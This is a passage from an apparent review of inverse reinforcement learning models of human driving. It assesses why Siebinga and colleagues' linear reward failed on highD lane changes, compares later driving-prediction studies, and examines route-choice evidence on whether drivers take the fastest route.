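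The flaw they identify is that the closeness feature measures only distance. It gives the same penalty to a car 20 metres ahead that is pulling away as to a truck 20 metres ahead that the driver is rapidly catching up with, although only the truck is a threat. People readily move in 20 metres behind the faster car, and the model can fit this behaviour only if they don't mind being 20 metres behind any vehicle, including the truck.

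The bell shape of the feature adds to the problem. A modelled driver brakes because of the extra penalty for each metre closer to the other vehicle. This extra penalty is largest at one spread from the other vehicle's centre, which is 15 metres in one of the two best settings Siebinga and colleagues found. At 5 metres, roughly where two cars touch, it is only about half as large. If the penalty gives a modelled driver no reason to brake at 15 metres, it therefore gives even less reason at 5.

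Siebinga and colleagues do not explain in the same detail why 493 drivers left the road. One possible cause is that their method let each weight be positive or negative. A move into the leftmost lane also brings a car nearer to the left edge of the road. Because the weights were fitted to that move alone, they could end up rewarding closeness to the edge, and the modelled driver might then continue past it.

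### Lane changes that no weights can explain

The model cannot produce some lane changes, whatever its weights. One is the move back to the right, which German drivers must make when the right lane is free. Once the driver in our example has passed the truck, the two lanes score the same, because the car can travel at the same speed in either, both have a centre to follow, and no other vehicle is near. Siebinga and colleagues left out moves to the right, which excluded many certain failures from the test, since a driver who overtakes and then returns makes one move in each direction.

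Adding a feature for the keep-right rule would close this gap. But no added feature of this kind would help with another case that Siebinga and colleagues describe, in which a driver joins a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck that is still some way ahead.

Suppose the driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second, the left lane is moving at 27, and a truck 80 metres ahead is doing 22. The driver will catch up with the truck in 10 seconds, and expects no gap in the left lane by then. Moving left now means a squared speed gap of 9 from this moment on. Staying means no speed gap for 10 seconds, and then one of 64. Over a horizon of T seconds, moving left has the smaller total if

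9T < 64(T − 10)

which requires T to be more than about 11.6 seconds. The speed weight multiplies both sides, so changing it makes no difference. Counting closeness would make the crowded lane even less attractive. A driver who looks a fifth of a second ahead will never make this move.

### How fair was the test?

The test favoured the model by giving each fitted driver its own training scene and perfect foresight. Other choices counted against it.

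The most important limitation is the short planning horizon of 0.2 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of steps, five, from Sadigh's work, and set the length of each step, 1/25 of a second, to match the frame rate of the drone's camera. They limited sideways acceleration to 1.63 metres per second squared, the highest value in the data. A car travelling straight can therefore move only about 3 centimetres sideways within the horizon, in a lane 4 metres wide. The modelled driver never considers a whole lane change, and drifts left only if every few centimetres bring an immediate gain. By contrast, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses horizons of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds to model people overtaking in a simple driving game. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that their horizon was very short and leave longer ones to future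 work, so their results do not show how this reward would perform with a reasonable horizon.

They also fitted each driver to a single lane change. They argue that more recordings would help only slightly, because the problem is in the features. The truck example partly supports this. A recording of the same person following a truck safely would require a closeness weight of at least 0.93, while the lane change requires one of at most 0.1, so no weight fits both. A driver fitted to both recordings would have a compromise weight, and might crash less often but would probably also miss more lane changes.

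A less obvious problem is that the modelled driver had different controls in the two stages. During fitting, it could set its speed directly, and could drop from 30 to 20 metres per second between one frame and the next. Siebinga and colleagues chose this because highD contains no direct measurements of acceleration. During prediction, the driver controlled acceleration instead, and could brake at no more than 6.63 metres per second squared. At that rate, a driver who is closing on a truck at 10 metres per second needs 1.5 seconds and 7.5 metres to match its speed, but the horizon covers only the next 2 metres of closing distance. Some of the 875 drivers may therefore have crashed because they braked too late, and not because their closeness weight was too small. (The limit for speeding up was 20.06 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary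 car can manage, so it is presumably an error in the recordings.)

Letting the driver set its speed directly also helps explain the failed fits. Raising the speed by 1 metre per second for one frame changes the speed feature at once but moves the car only 4 centimetres, which barely affects the other features. The sign of the speed weight therefore almost entirely determines whether the reward curves upward or downward along the road.

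Siebinga and colleagues say they used the same fitting procedure as Sadigh, but do not mention the regulariser that Levine and Koltun use to get the search past valleys in the reward. The file *irl.py*, which works with *world.py*, has a simpler version that subtracts 0.1 from the curvature for every control and never removes it. In Siebinga and colleagues' model, the speed feature contributes a curvature of twice its weight, so subtracting 0.1 would offset a positive speed weight only up to 0.05. The search seems to have been heading for larger values, for which this would not have been enough.

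Some of the successful fits may also be doubtful. Siebinga and colleagues say that a fit fails when the determinant of −H is negative. But if the reward curves upward in two directions, the two minus signs cancel and the determinant is positive, even though the path is not at a peak. Levine and Koltun guard against this at the start of the search by requiring the reward to curve downward in every direction. The scripts are public, as *Code accompanying the paper "Validating human driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicle controllers"* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021), so anyone could repeat the fits with a regulariser or a limit on the signs.

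The 40.2% comes from scenes in which every human changed lane, so a rule that drivers always change lane would have scored 100%. The test measures how often the model misses a lane change, but not how often it predicts one when the human stays in lane. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026), which fits a model of competing drivers to highD, includes both cases. About 21.5% of its samples are cut-ins and the rest are drivers staying in lane, so the same rule would be right about a fifth of the time. It also sets aside 30% of its samples for testing, which Siebinga and colleagues considered unnecessary.

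### A later test with different features

The closest later test, *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023), uses the same approximate likelihood but changes several of the choices that caused trouble. It fitted a linear reward to lane changes from highD and two American highways. The target speed is the mean speed of the four nearest vehicles rather than the driver's own maximum. Features that are already penalties can't have negative weights, so the model can't reward driving at the wrong speed. The closeness features divide distance by a vehicle's own speed. The paper calls the result time to collision, although it is closer to the time gap. Each trajectory runs from two seconds before the car crosses the line to five seconds after.

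To test whether drivers keep further away from vehicles that behave unpredictably, the researchers compared a basic reward with an extended one that accounts for this unpredictability. On eight highD lane changes kept for testing, the average distance between the modelled and human paths was 4.39 (presumably metres) with the basic reward and 4.13 with the extended one. On the American recordings, the extended reward lowered the error by 1% to 14%.

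An average error of 4 metres is small compared with the roughly 200 metres that a car at the average highD speed covers in seven seconds, but it is also about the width of a lane. The average does not show whether the model's car was slightly behind where it should be or beside it, perhaps inside another vehicle. One of the features penalises distance from the lane that the human moved into, so the model is given the target lane from the start. The study is therefore some evidence that a linear reward can describe how people change lanes once they have decided to, but it does not test whether the reward can predict that decision, which is where the model of Siebinga and colleagues failed most often.

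### Which of the six claims failed

The highD evidence is strongest against the choice of features and the short horizon, but it cannot separate their effects. In the truck example, fixing either would be enough. With a horizon long enough to count the whole speed gain, a driver would change lane if their closeness weight were no more than 1.05, and would rather follow the truck than hit it if the weight were at least 0.93. A driver with a weight of 1 meets both conditions. We could also keep the short horizon and replace the closeness feature with one that accounts for closing speed, as in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If this lowered the closeness of the new position from 0.9 to 0.15, the upper limit on the weight would be 0.084 / 0.05 = 1.68, and the same driver would again behave sensibly. In the crowded left lane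 example, however, only a longer horizon could explain the move.

The test did not cover the claim that drivers foresee what others will do, because the modelled drivers were given this knowledge. It also did not cover the claim that all drivers share the same weights, because each modelled driver had its own.

Noise does not explain the crashes. A noisily rational driver with a closeness weight of −0.1, choosing between following the truck for a reward of −1.01 and hitting it for −0.26, would hit it with probability 0.68. Noise might explain some of the missed lane changes, though. *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga's 2024 thesis, summarises his later study of the same recordings, which found that drivers respond to similar scenes in different ways. Some brake when they come up behind a slower vehicle and others change lane, and those who brake do so by different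 amounts. A model that always gives the same answer for a scene would be wrong about many of these drivers unless its weights captured how they differ. But highD normally shows each driver only once, so we can't tell from it whether the same person would choose differently on another day.

With these features, the model cannot represent a driver who refuses to hit another vehicle however much speed they would gain. Closeness never exceeds 1, so a large enough gain in speed always outweighs it. Even the driver with a weight of 1 would rather hit a truck travelling 10 metres per second below the speed limit than follow it, since following scores −4.1 and hitting the truck at the speed limit scores −1. Real drivers do not choose to crash to avoid following a slow truck. A feature that grows without limit as the gap closes would prevent this, and the reward would still be linear.

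Whether drivers maximise anything remains open, because a modelled driver with better features and a longer horizon might have made the same lane changes as the humans. Siebinga argues in his thesis that people do not continuously optimise their driving. He proposes that they keep to a plan until the risk they perceive passes a personal threshold, and then look for a new plan that is good enough. He bases this on earlier research and on experiments with pairs of drivers in a simulator, not on the model's failures on the highD data.

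## Linear reward models fitted to recorded driving

Other researchers have fitted linear rewards to recorded driving and got better results than Siebinga and colleagues, in some studies with average errors of two or three metres after five seconds. They also gave the modelled driver a longer horizon, different features and a different way of choosing. In most of these studies, a program first generates a set of complete short drives, or *candidates*, and the reward is only used to rank them. A good result may therefore depend as much on the candidates as on the reward.

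### Tuning a car by example

Planners in self-driving cars often use a linear reward whose weights engineers tune by hand. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, instead fitted the weights to a person's driving in a Volkswagen prototype. Their twelve features include speed, acceleration, jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), distance from the lane centre and the curb, and places where the car may have to stop, such as zebra crossings. The planner generated about 4,000 candidate trajectories at each planning step. The fit assumed a noisily rational driver, but the car drove the highest-reward trajectory that met its safety constraints.

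The baseline was a set of weights that an expert had tuned for general driving. Starting from these weights, the fit brought the car's chosen path closer to the human's by 22% on a straight test section and by 4% on a curvy one. Starting from random weights, it achieved improvements of 73% and 43%, but random weights are easy to improve on.

These results suggest that fitting can save an engineer a lot of work. They are weaker evidence that it finds better weights, because the fitted weights were specialised for one kind of road, while the expert's had to work on all of them. Even with this advantage, the fitted weights did only 4% better on the curvy section.

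Rosbach and colleagues recorded only static surroundings and switched off the recognition of other road users, so their study does not cover how people respond to other cars. During playback, they also returned the car to the human's position after every planning step, so a slight drift towards the curb could not build up. In the highD test, the modelled drivers were not reset in this way, and their errors could carry forward until the end of the track.

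### Ranking ready-made drives in traffic

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Huang, Wu and Lv, does include other traffic. They picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, from the NGSIM recordings of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 made between 7:50 and 8:05 am.

Each scene has up to 33 candidate trajectories, each lasting 5 seconds. These combine eleven final speeds, from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it, with the current lane and the lanes on either side. The modelled driver is noisily rational, and the reward has eight features: speed, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk, risk from the car ahead, risk from the car behind, collisions, and the braking that the driver forces on others.

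The risk from the car ahead is

exp(−gap / own speed)

which is 0.37 at a time gap of one second and 0.14 at two seconds. The formula gives the same risk whether the car ahead is pulling away or slowing down. The long horizon makes up for this. A driver who is closing on a truck at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres of the gap in 5 seconds, so a candidate that keeps closing in collects a larger and larger penalty.

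Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at −10, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1, and found that this made the model more accurate than fitting the weight did. This makes sense because recordings without crashes contain little information about how much worse a crash would be than tailgating.

The other studies also kept collision avoidance out of the fit. Rosbach and colleagues' planner applied separate safety constraints, and the sampler in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, generated only collision-free paths. In the highD test, only the fitted reward was there to prevent crashes, and 875 drivers crashed. The other studies' better results therefore do not show that a fitted linear reward can prevent collisions by itself.

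### Three guesses against one

Huang and colleagues measured how far the predicted car was from the real one after 5 seconds. On scenes kept for testing, the average distance was 2.07 metres with weights fitted to each driver and 2.68 metres with one set shared by all drivers. It was 4.50 metres for two standard traffic formulas, the intelligent driver model for following and MOBIL for changing lane, and 4.99 metres for a model in which everyone keeps a constant speed. These averages don't measure how often a model picked the wrong lane.

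The comparison also favours the reward models. Huang and colleagues took the three most probable candidates from each reward model and counted only the one that finished closest to the human driver, while the other models had one prediction each.

We can estimate how much extra guesses help. The candidates change speed smoothly over the 5 seconds, so a final speed that is 1 metre per second higher moves the end point 2.5 metres further along the road. Suppose a driver stays in lane and finishes 5 metres ahead of where a constant speed would have led, so that the constant-speed model is wrong by 5 metres, about its average error in the study. If the model had two extra guesses, one 2.5 metres ahead of the first and one 2.5 metres behind, its closest guess would be wrong by 2.5 metres, slightly less than the average error for the shared weights. Even if we drew three of the 33 candidates at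 random, the closest would finish 4.6 metres from this driver on average.

The fitted rewards did much better than random choice, so they capture something about these drivers. But the study does not show that shared weights predict better than simply assuming that people continue at roughly their current speed.

On the training scenes, the fitted model assigned the drive that the human took a geometric mean probability of about 13% with individual weights and 9% with shared ones. A random choice among 33 candidates would give it 3%. The reward therefore narrows down what a driver will do, but most of the probability still goes to drives that the human did not take. Drivers may be that inconsistent, or the features may omit something that drivers respond to consistently.

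### Shared weights and individual weights

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of weights in several versions of the model. The figures are average errors in metres on the test scenes.

| Version of the model | Individual weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| All features, and other cars react to the driver | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| No feature for the braking forced on others | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Other cars keep to their recorded paths | 2.15 | 3.17 |
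| Full model, but with a forecast of where other cars will go | 2.32 | 2.72 |

Giving each driver individual weights lowered the full model's error by 23%, a statistically clear difference. This seems to be strong evidence that drivers differ in what they care about, but there are two reasons for caution.

The training and test scenes overlap. Huang and colleagues cut each vehicle's recording, which lasted 50 to 70 seconds, into 50 scenes of 5 seconds each. Without overlap, those scenes would take up 250 seconds. In a 60-second recording, neighbouring scenes start only about 1.1 seconds apart and share almost 4 of their 5 seconds. Huang and colleagues chose 35 scenes at random for training and kept the other 15 for testing, so on average more than nine in ten test scenes have a training scene immediately before or after them.

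Fitting seven weights to 35 scenes can tune them to the traffic around a driver during that minute, although seven weights are too few to memorise the scenes. The shared weights were fitted to 150 scenes of 20 vehicles, so they were much less tuned to any one driver's traffic. Testing whether drivers' weights are stable would require recordings of the same people on another day, which NGSIM does not provide.

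The table suggests the other reason, which is that individual weights can apparently make up for most of a missing feature. Removing the feature for forced braking raised the error by 27% with shared weights, but by only 6% with individual ones. For example, two drivers may have identical preferences, but one has a line of cars close behind in the next lane and the other has nobody there. The first stays in lane to avoid forcing the others to brake, and the second changes lane. A model without the forced-braking feature can still fit both, by giving the first driver a strong dislike of sideways acceleration and the second a weak one. The drivers' weights then differ even though only the traffic around them was different. Some of the remaining 23% may arise in the same way, since the full model surely lacks other features.

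The third row of the table concerns how other drivers respond. In the full model, a car behind brakes if the modelled driver cuts in too close. When Huang and colleagues made the other cars keep to their recorded paths instead, the model fitted the training scenes slightly better and the test scenes worse. The recorded cars had already adjusted to the human driver's actions. If the human pulled out and the car behind made room, its recorded path suits pulling out, but the same path may make other reasonable manoeuvres look dangerous. The human's choice then seems better than it was, which distorts the fitted reward weights.

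The full model also relies on those recorded paths until the modelled driver gets in another car's way. A self-driving car has to predict the paths other cars will take. When Huang and colleagues used predicted paths instead of recorded ones in the test scenes, the advantage of individual weights shrank from 0.61 to 0.41 metres.

A car also can't fit individual weights to a stranger it has observed for only three seconds. The figure for shared weights and forecast traffic, 2.72 metres, is therefore the most relevant for predicting other drivers. Individual weights are more useful for making a car drive like its owner, which Huang and colleagues see as the main application.

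Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* that most inverse reinforcement learning fails to capture the diversity of human behaviour. They learn a distribution of rewards from data instead of a single reward, so the car can infer during an encounter which reward fits the other driver. Sadigh's car did something similar with two sets of weights, but she had adjusted one of them by hand.

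### Concern for other drivers

The feature for forced braking is one way to represent a driver who cares about others. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) tested the same idea earlier by fitting a linear cost to NGSIM data with and without a courtesy feature. The version with the feature reproduced the human driving more accurately.

Concern for others may seem to require a different kind of model, but it fits easily into a linear reward. If a driver counts another person's reward at a fraction λ of their own, the total is

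w · φ(self) + λ w · φ(other)

which is again a weighted sum of features. The second group of features simply describes the other car.

In the truck example, changing lane was better for the driver by 0.34. Suppose that it forces the car coming up in the left lane to slow from 2 metres per second below the limit to 6 below, which raises its squared speed gap from 4 to 36, and raises its closeness to another car from 0.1 to 0.6. With the same weights as before, the other person loses

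(0.04 × 32) + (1 × 0.5) = 1.78

The driver still changes lane if λ is below 0.34 / 1.78, or about 0.19, so a driver who counts other people's losses at a fifth of their own stays behind the truck.

However, a purely selfish driver with a closeness weight of −2 also stays behind the truck, because pulling out risks a collision from behind. We therefore can't tell from a single refusal to pull out whether a driver is being courteous or cautious. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by including the risk from the car behind as a separate feature. Their courtesy feature also adds up the braking of every car affected, so pulling out in front of a queue lowers the reward more than pulling out in front of a single car at the same distance. If drivers are more reluctant to pull out in front of the queue, caution about the nearest car can't explain the difference. The improvement in average error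 doesn't show whether drivers are more reluctant in that case.

Other cars may also matter to a driver because they are hard to predict. Samavi (2021), in *Accounting for Unpredictability in Autonomous Driving Behaviour*, tested his fitting method on a linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. He then added the unpredictability of surrounding drivers to a reward for lane changes. In the later test on eight German lane changes, a feature of this kind lowered the average error by about 6%. The courtesy feature with individual weights lowered it by the same amount, but eight lane changes are too few to compare the two.

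### The same reward, fitted in different ways

The fitting method can matter as much as the features. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the same linear reward to recordings from two American roundabouts. One set of recordings had 113 drives in which people crossed a roundabout freely, and the other had 233 pairs in which one car merged while another was already going round. The features for free driving were the squared speed gap, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk. For merging, Wu and colleagues added two features based on a one-second prediction of how close the cars will come to each other and whether they will reach the crossing point at the same time.

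The three methods differ in the alternatives they consider:

- Wu and colleagues' own method compares each recorded drive with many sampled ones.
- A second method considers only the best drive under the current weights. It comes from *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, in which Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) learned the styles of individual drivers.
- The third is Levine and Koltun's quadratic approximation, which looks only at small variations on the recorded drive.

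Wu and colleagues also trained a neural network that took the trajectories as input instead of chosen features. The table gives their measure of the distance, in metres, between predicted and real drives. New sites are places absent from the training data.

| Method | Free driving, same site | Free driving, new site | Merging, same site | Merging, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sampled drives | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
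| Single best drive | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Quadratic approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neural network | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

We can't compare these small distances with the 2 metres in Huang and colleagues' study. The alternatives here share the recorded drive's destination as well as its starting point, so the model mostly has to predict how a person gets there. The printed formula also divides the square root of the summed squared errors by the number of time steps. If taken literally, this would turn a constant error of 1 metre over 50 steps into 0.14. The differences between rows are more informative than the distances themselves.

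In the test on merging drivers, sampling many drives gave half the error of the other two methods. The single-best-drive method in effect ignores noise, because the only alternative it uses is the perfect drive. Sampling allows for drivers who choose a good but imperfect option, so part of the improvement probably comes from assuming noise. Part may also come from knowledge about driving built into the sampler. It generates speeds close to the physical maximum, on the grounds that people tend to drive that way, and for merging cars it includes both yielding and going first.

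The mix of samples also affects the result, because a noisily rational driver becomes more likely to yield when the sampler produces more ways of yielding. Wu and colleagues therefore resampled the drives so that each region of the feature space had roughly the same number of samples. This lowered the error for free driving from 0.26 to 0.21. For merging, it made the recorded drives more probable under the model but slightly increased the distance error.

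The neural network had to learn its features from 80 free drives or 150 merging pairs, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may be too little data. Its poor results show that well-chosen features are valuable when data are scarce, but they don't test whether the reward is linear. Testing that would require giving the network the same features as the linear reward and letting it combine them freely.

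### One set of weights for every situation

The linear rewards worked well for merging at a new site, but for free driving the best method's error rose from 0.21 to 0.74. Relative to a weight of 1 on forward acceleration, the weight on jerk was 0.363 for free driving and 0.007 for merging, which taken literally would mean that drivers almost stop caring about a smooth ride when they merge. The weight on speed changed only from 0.14 to 0.10.

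Wu and colleagues interpret the weights in roughly this way, but the change in the jerk weight may be partly an artefact. They divided each feature by its highest value in the dataset. If the highest squared jerk is ten times larger in one set of recordings, perhaps because of a single abrupt stop, the fitted weight will be ten times larger for the same preferences. Forward acceleration and jerk also tend to rise together, so the fit can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions.

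Rosbach and colleagues treat using different weights in different situations as a normal part of the method. They fitted separate rewards to straight and curvy roads, and describe this as a way to extend what a linear reward can cover. A follow-up, *Driving Style Encoder* (2019), adapts the reward to the situation automatically. Huang and colleagues assumed that a driver's weights stay constant because motorway driving is fairly uniform, but concede that this assumption may not hold on real roads.

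As with closeness in the rain, a modeller can keep the reward linear by adding a feature for jerk while merging. But each situation that needs separate treatment adds more weights to fit, and the model loses the simplicity that made it attractive. This approach also gives no guidance for situations that were not in the recordings.

### How much the reward has to explain

As the features and candidates become more sophisticated, the reward contributes less to the predictions. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a feature that measures how closely a driver follows the intelligent driver model, a traffic formula. Another feature depends on the driver's short-term goal, which typically follows from a decision such as whether to yield. If the paper's reward model predicts people well, that may be because of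 the traffic formula, since the reward would closely fit a driver who follows the formula without maximising anything.

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) also uses a linear cost, but only to rank candidate plans by speed, comfort, traffic rules and safety. A separate module generates the plans and predicts how other road users will react to each one. The researchers chose a linear cost to keep the system interpretable, so that an engineer can see why one plan ranked above another.

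The weights have this clear meaning only when combined with the candidates. Huang and colleagues warn that their reward may be tailored to the drives it had to rank, and that using it for a driver who can choose any action needs further study. For example, their speed feature is the car's speed, with no limit or preferred value, so given enough time on an empty road, a driver with a positive weight on it would keep accelerating. The model never does this because none of its candidates ends more than 5 metres per second faster than it began.

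## Evidence from drivers' choice of route

Researchers can test the same model on route choice with fewer complications. The road network fixes the options, so they don't need a program to generate candidate drives. At each junction a driver has only a few ways to go, and a map gives the length, road types and turns of every route. Travel time is harder to measure, but researchers can estimate it from the speeds of other vehicles. GPS devices also record whole trips cheaply, often many by the same person.

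There are too many possible routes to list, because every junction multiplies them. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in a review, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, that the analyst also doesn't observe which routes a traveller considered. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids listing routes by treating a trip as a series of choices. The state is the road segment the driver is on, the action is the turn at the end of that segment, and the planning horizon extends to the destination.

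### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a linear reward to the routes of 25 taxi drivers, using the maximum-entropy version of the noisily rational driver model. Their GPS data covered 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too roundabout or too noisy, fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest, and kept the remaining 7,403 trips for testing.

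The reward has 22 features. Most count the miles of a route on roads of a certain type, speed or number of lanes, and the others count turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. All the drivers share one set of weights. The model had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

A baseline that always predicted the fastest route, based on the speed of each road, matched at least 90% of the driver's route by distance on 43.1% of the test trips. The fitted reward did so on 53.0%. Much of the gain comes from allowing for noise. Maximum margin planning, an earlier method for finding weights under which the driver's route scores clearly higher than every alternative, reached only 46.6%. Ziebart and colleagues explain that it works poorly when no single reward makes all the recorded routes optimal. A Boltzmann-rational model, which allows for noise in the current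 choice but not in later ones, reached 50.8%.

The fastest-route baseline ignores congestion and the wait at a left turn, so the model could outperform it even if taxi drivers cared only about time. If a left turn takes 20 seconds on average, a driver who cares only about time will make one only if it saves at least 20 seconds elsewhere. The fitted weight on left turns may therefore correct a poor estimate of travel time rather than reflect a dislike of turning.

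### What a more flexible reward adds

Researchers at Google had better estimates of travel time and far more trips. They fitted rewards to 110 million trips and evaluated them on another 10 million (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, 2023). The features include each road segment's predicted travel time, estimated from past traffic, and its length, surface, speed limit and type. Each region has its own weights.

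The researchers compared several kinds of reward in nine metropolitan areas, including Syracuse and Manila. The table shows how often each reward's highest-scoring route exactly matched the driver's route. The researchers fitted four of the rewards with their own method, which treats the driver as noisily rational for the first few junctions and as deterministic after that.

| How the model scores a route | Cars | Two-wheelers |
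|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate weight for every road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus separate weights | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The neural network can combine the features in any way, yet it matched only 0.7 percentage points more car trips than the linear reward. The average overlap between predicted and real car routes fell slightly, from 69.65% to 69.55%. If drivers' trade-offs between these features were strongly nonlinear, the network should have outperformed the linear reward by more.

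Giving every road segment its own weight helped much more, adding 3.7 points for cars. This reward is still linear, since each segment is a feature that equals 1 if the route uses it and 0 otherwise. The simpler linear reward therefore seems to fall short mainly because its features miss something about particular roads that drivers respond to, beyond length, surface and speed limit.

A separate weight for a road segment can reflect something other than a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The fitted model corrected the error by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. Taken literally, that reward would mean that drivers like going through the gate. Unlike a weight on road type, a separate weight also can't help predict whether drivers will use a road that has just opened.

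*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports a 15.9% relative improvement in accuracy for cars with its final worldwide model. The share of exact matches rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, so the best model still got about half the routes at least partly wrong. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so some of the matches may only reflect people following directions.

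### How often drivers take the fastest route

The fastest-route baselines in both studies were wrong more than half the time. Other researchers have directly compared the routes drivers take with the fastest ones. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked 143 commuters around Minneapolis and St Paul for up to 13 weeks and identified 25,157 trips. They estimated the speed on each road from the same vehicles, then compared each trip with the fastest route at that time of day. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, made a similar comparison for taxis in Shenzhen on a single weekday.

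| Trips | Exactly on the fastest route | At most 10% of the route different |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis–St Paul, all trips | 34% | 40% |
| Minneapolis–St Paul, commutes | 13.5% | 21.7% |
| Shenzhen taxis | 28% | 38.2% |

Most of the detours were short. In Minneapolis, about half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than 5 minutes longer. These figures include the 34% of trips that followed the fastest route. Of the other trips, therefore, about a quarter lost less than 30 seconds, some 60% lost between 30 seconds and 5 minutes, and 15% lost more. Five minutes is a fifth of the average commute there, so the larger losses matter. About 30% of commutes took at least 20% longer than necessary.

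These results rule out a deterministic driver who minimises travel time as the researchers measured it. They are much weaker evidence against a noisily rational one. Suppose a driver has two routes to choose from, and each extra minute lowers a route's reward by 0.4. The driver takes the slower route 45% of the time if it takes 30 seconds longer, but only 12% of the time if it takes 5 minutes longer. Such a driver would often miss the fastest route but seldom lose much time. Longer trips usually offer more routes that are nearly as good, so the share of exact matches with the fastest route should fall with distance. Zhu and Levinson found that it fell to about 5% for destinations 20 miles away, then rose slightly for the longest trips.

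In *Understanding individual routing behaviour* (2016), Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues followed 526 private cars in four European cities for 18 months. They compared each driver's favourite route for a regular journey with up to three routes suggested by an online routing service. In about 53% of cases, the favourite was not the service's first suggestion. For about 34% of regular journeys, none of the routes the driver used matched any of the suggestions.

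Lima and colleagues conclude that preferred routes do not minimise the cost of travel. This conclusion is too strong, because they did not measure how much time the drivers lost. Their comparison counts a preferred route as a failure whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes longer than the suggested route. They also acknowledge that the suggested routes are optimal only by the service's own estimates.

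### Other features, poor information or no maximising

Some of the gap is probably measurement error. Zhu and Levinson averaged speeds over several weeks, so a driver who left the motorway one morning to avoid a queue may have taken the fastest route that day and still count as having missed it. They also could not detect stops shorter than five minutes, so a parent who drops a child at school on the way to work seems to be making a pointless detour.

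Three explanations remain for the rest. Drivers may care about things other than time, have poor information about the alternatives, or not be looking for the best route.

Good evidence supports the first explanation. Rewards with more features predicted new trips better in both Pittsburgh and the Google study, which would be unlikely if the deviations were random. Tang, Levinson and Cheng found that the use of longer routes depended partly on the number of turns and the driver's age. In the European data, the suggested routes strayed slightly further from a straight line between start and destination than the drivers' own routes did. This may mean that drivers give more weight to distance or directness than the routing service does. Drivers could also be following a simple rule, such as always taking the road that points most nearly towards the destination.

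Drivers may also have poor information about travel times. Zhu and Levinson recruited people likely to be affected by a major bridge that reopened during the study, and some may not yet have known how long the new route took. Experience doesn't necessarily correct this, because someone who never tries another road can't learn that it is faster. Lima and colleagues found that drivers took only one route over 18 months for a third of regular journeys.

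One way to model such a driver is to assume that they always take the route with the lowest perceived cost, as Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) do in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*. In their model, the perceived cost of each road varies with the person, the trip and the traffic. As with rewards, many sets of costs fit the same route, so Kim and colleagues keep the costs close to measured travel times. The fitted costs still mix drivers' beliefs with their preferences, since a road may have a high perceived cost because the driver thinks it is slow or because the driver finds it ugly.

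Zhu and Levinson's attempt to reproduce commuters' routes has the same ambiguity. They first applied five simple rules, including least time, least distance and most motorway. Together, the rules reproduced 25% of the observed routes, where a route counted as reproduced if at least 90% of it matched. They then randomly changed the travel time on every road and found the fastest route, repeating this 192 times. This reproduced up to 44% of the routes. The random changes could equally stand for drivers' mistakes about travel times or for preferences that differ from road to road. Allowing a model 192 guesses is also a generous test, and it still missed more than half of the routes.

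A driver who doesn't maximise might satisfice, and keep to any route that is quick enough. The many small losses in Minneapolis fit this idea, but they fit a noisily rational driver as well. A researcher would have to change something about the choice to separate the explanations. In an invented example, route A takes 22 minutes and route B takes 20, and three drivers all take A every day:

- Anna knows both times, but B has three left turns and she dislikes each as much as a minute of driving.
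- Ben wrongly believes that B takes 23 minutes.
- Carla is content with any route under 25 minutes and has never looked for another.

The three drivers have identical GPS records. If a researcher tells them all that B takes 20 minutes, only Ben switches. If roadworks instead add 2 minutes to A, Anna and Ben switch, because A now takes 24 minutes and they treat B as if it took 23, but Carla stays. The two changes together distinguish all three drivers. With real people, a researcher would need to test changes of several sizes, because a driver like Anna who minded left turns more would also have stayed on A after the roadworks.

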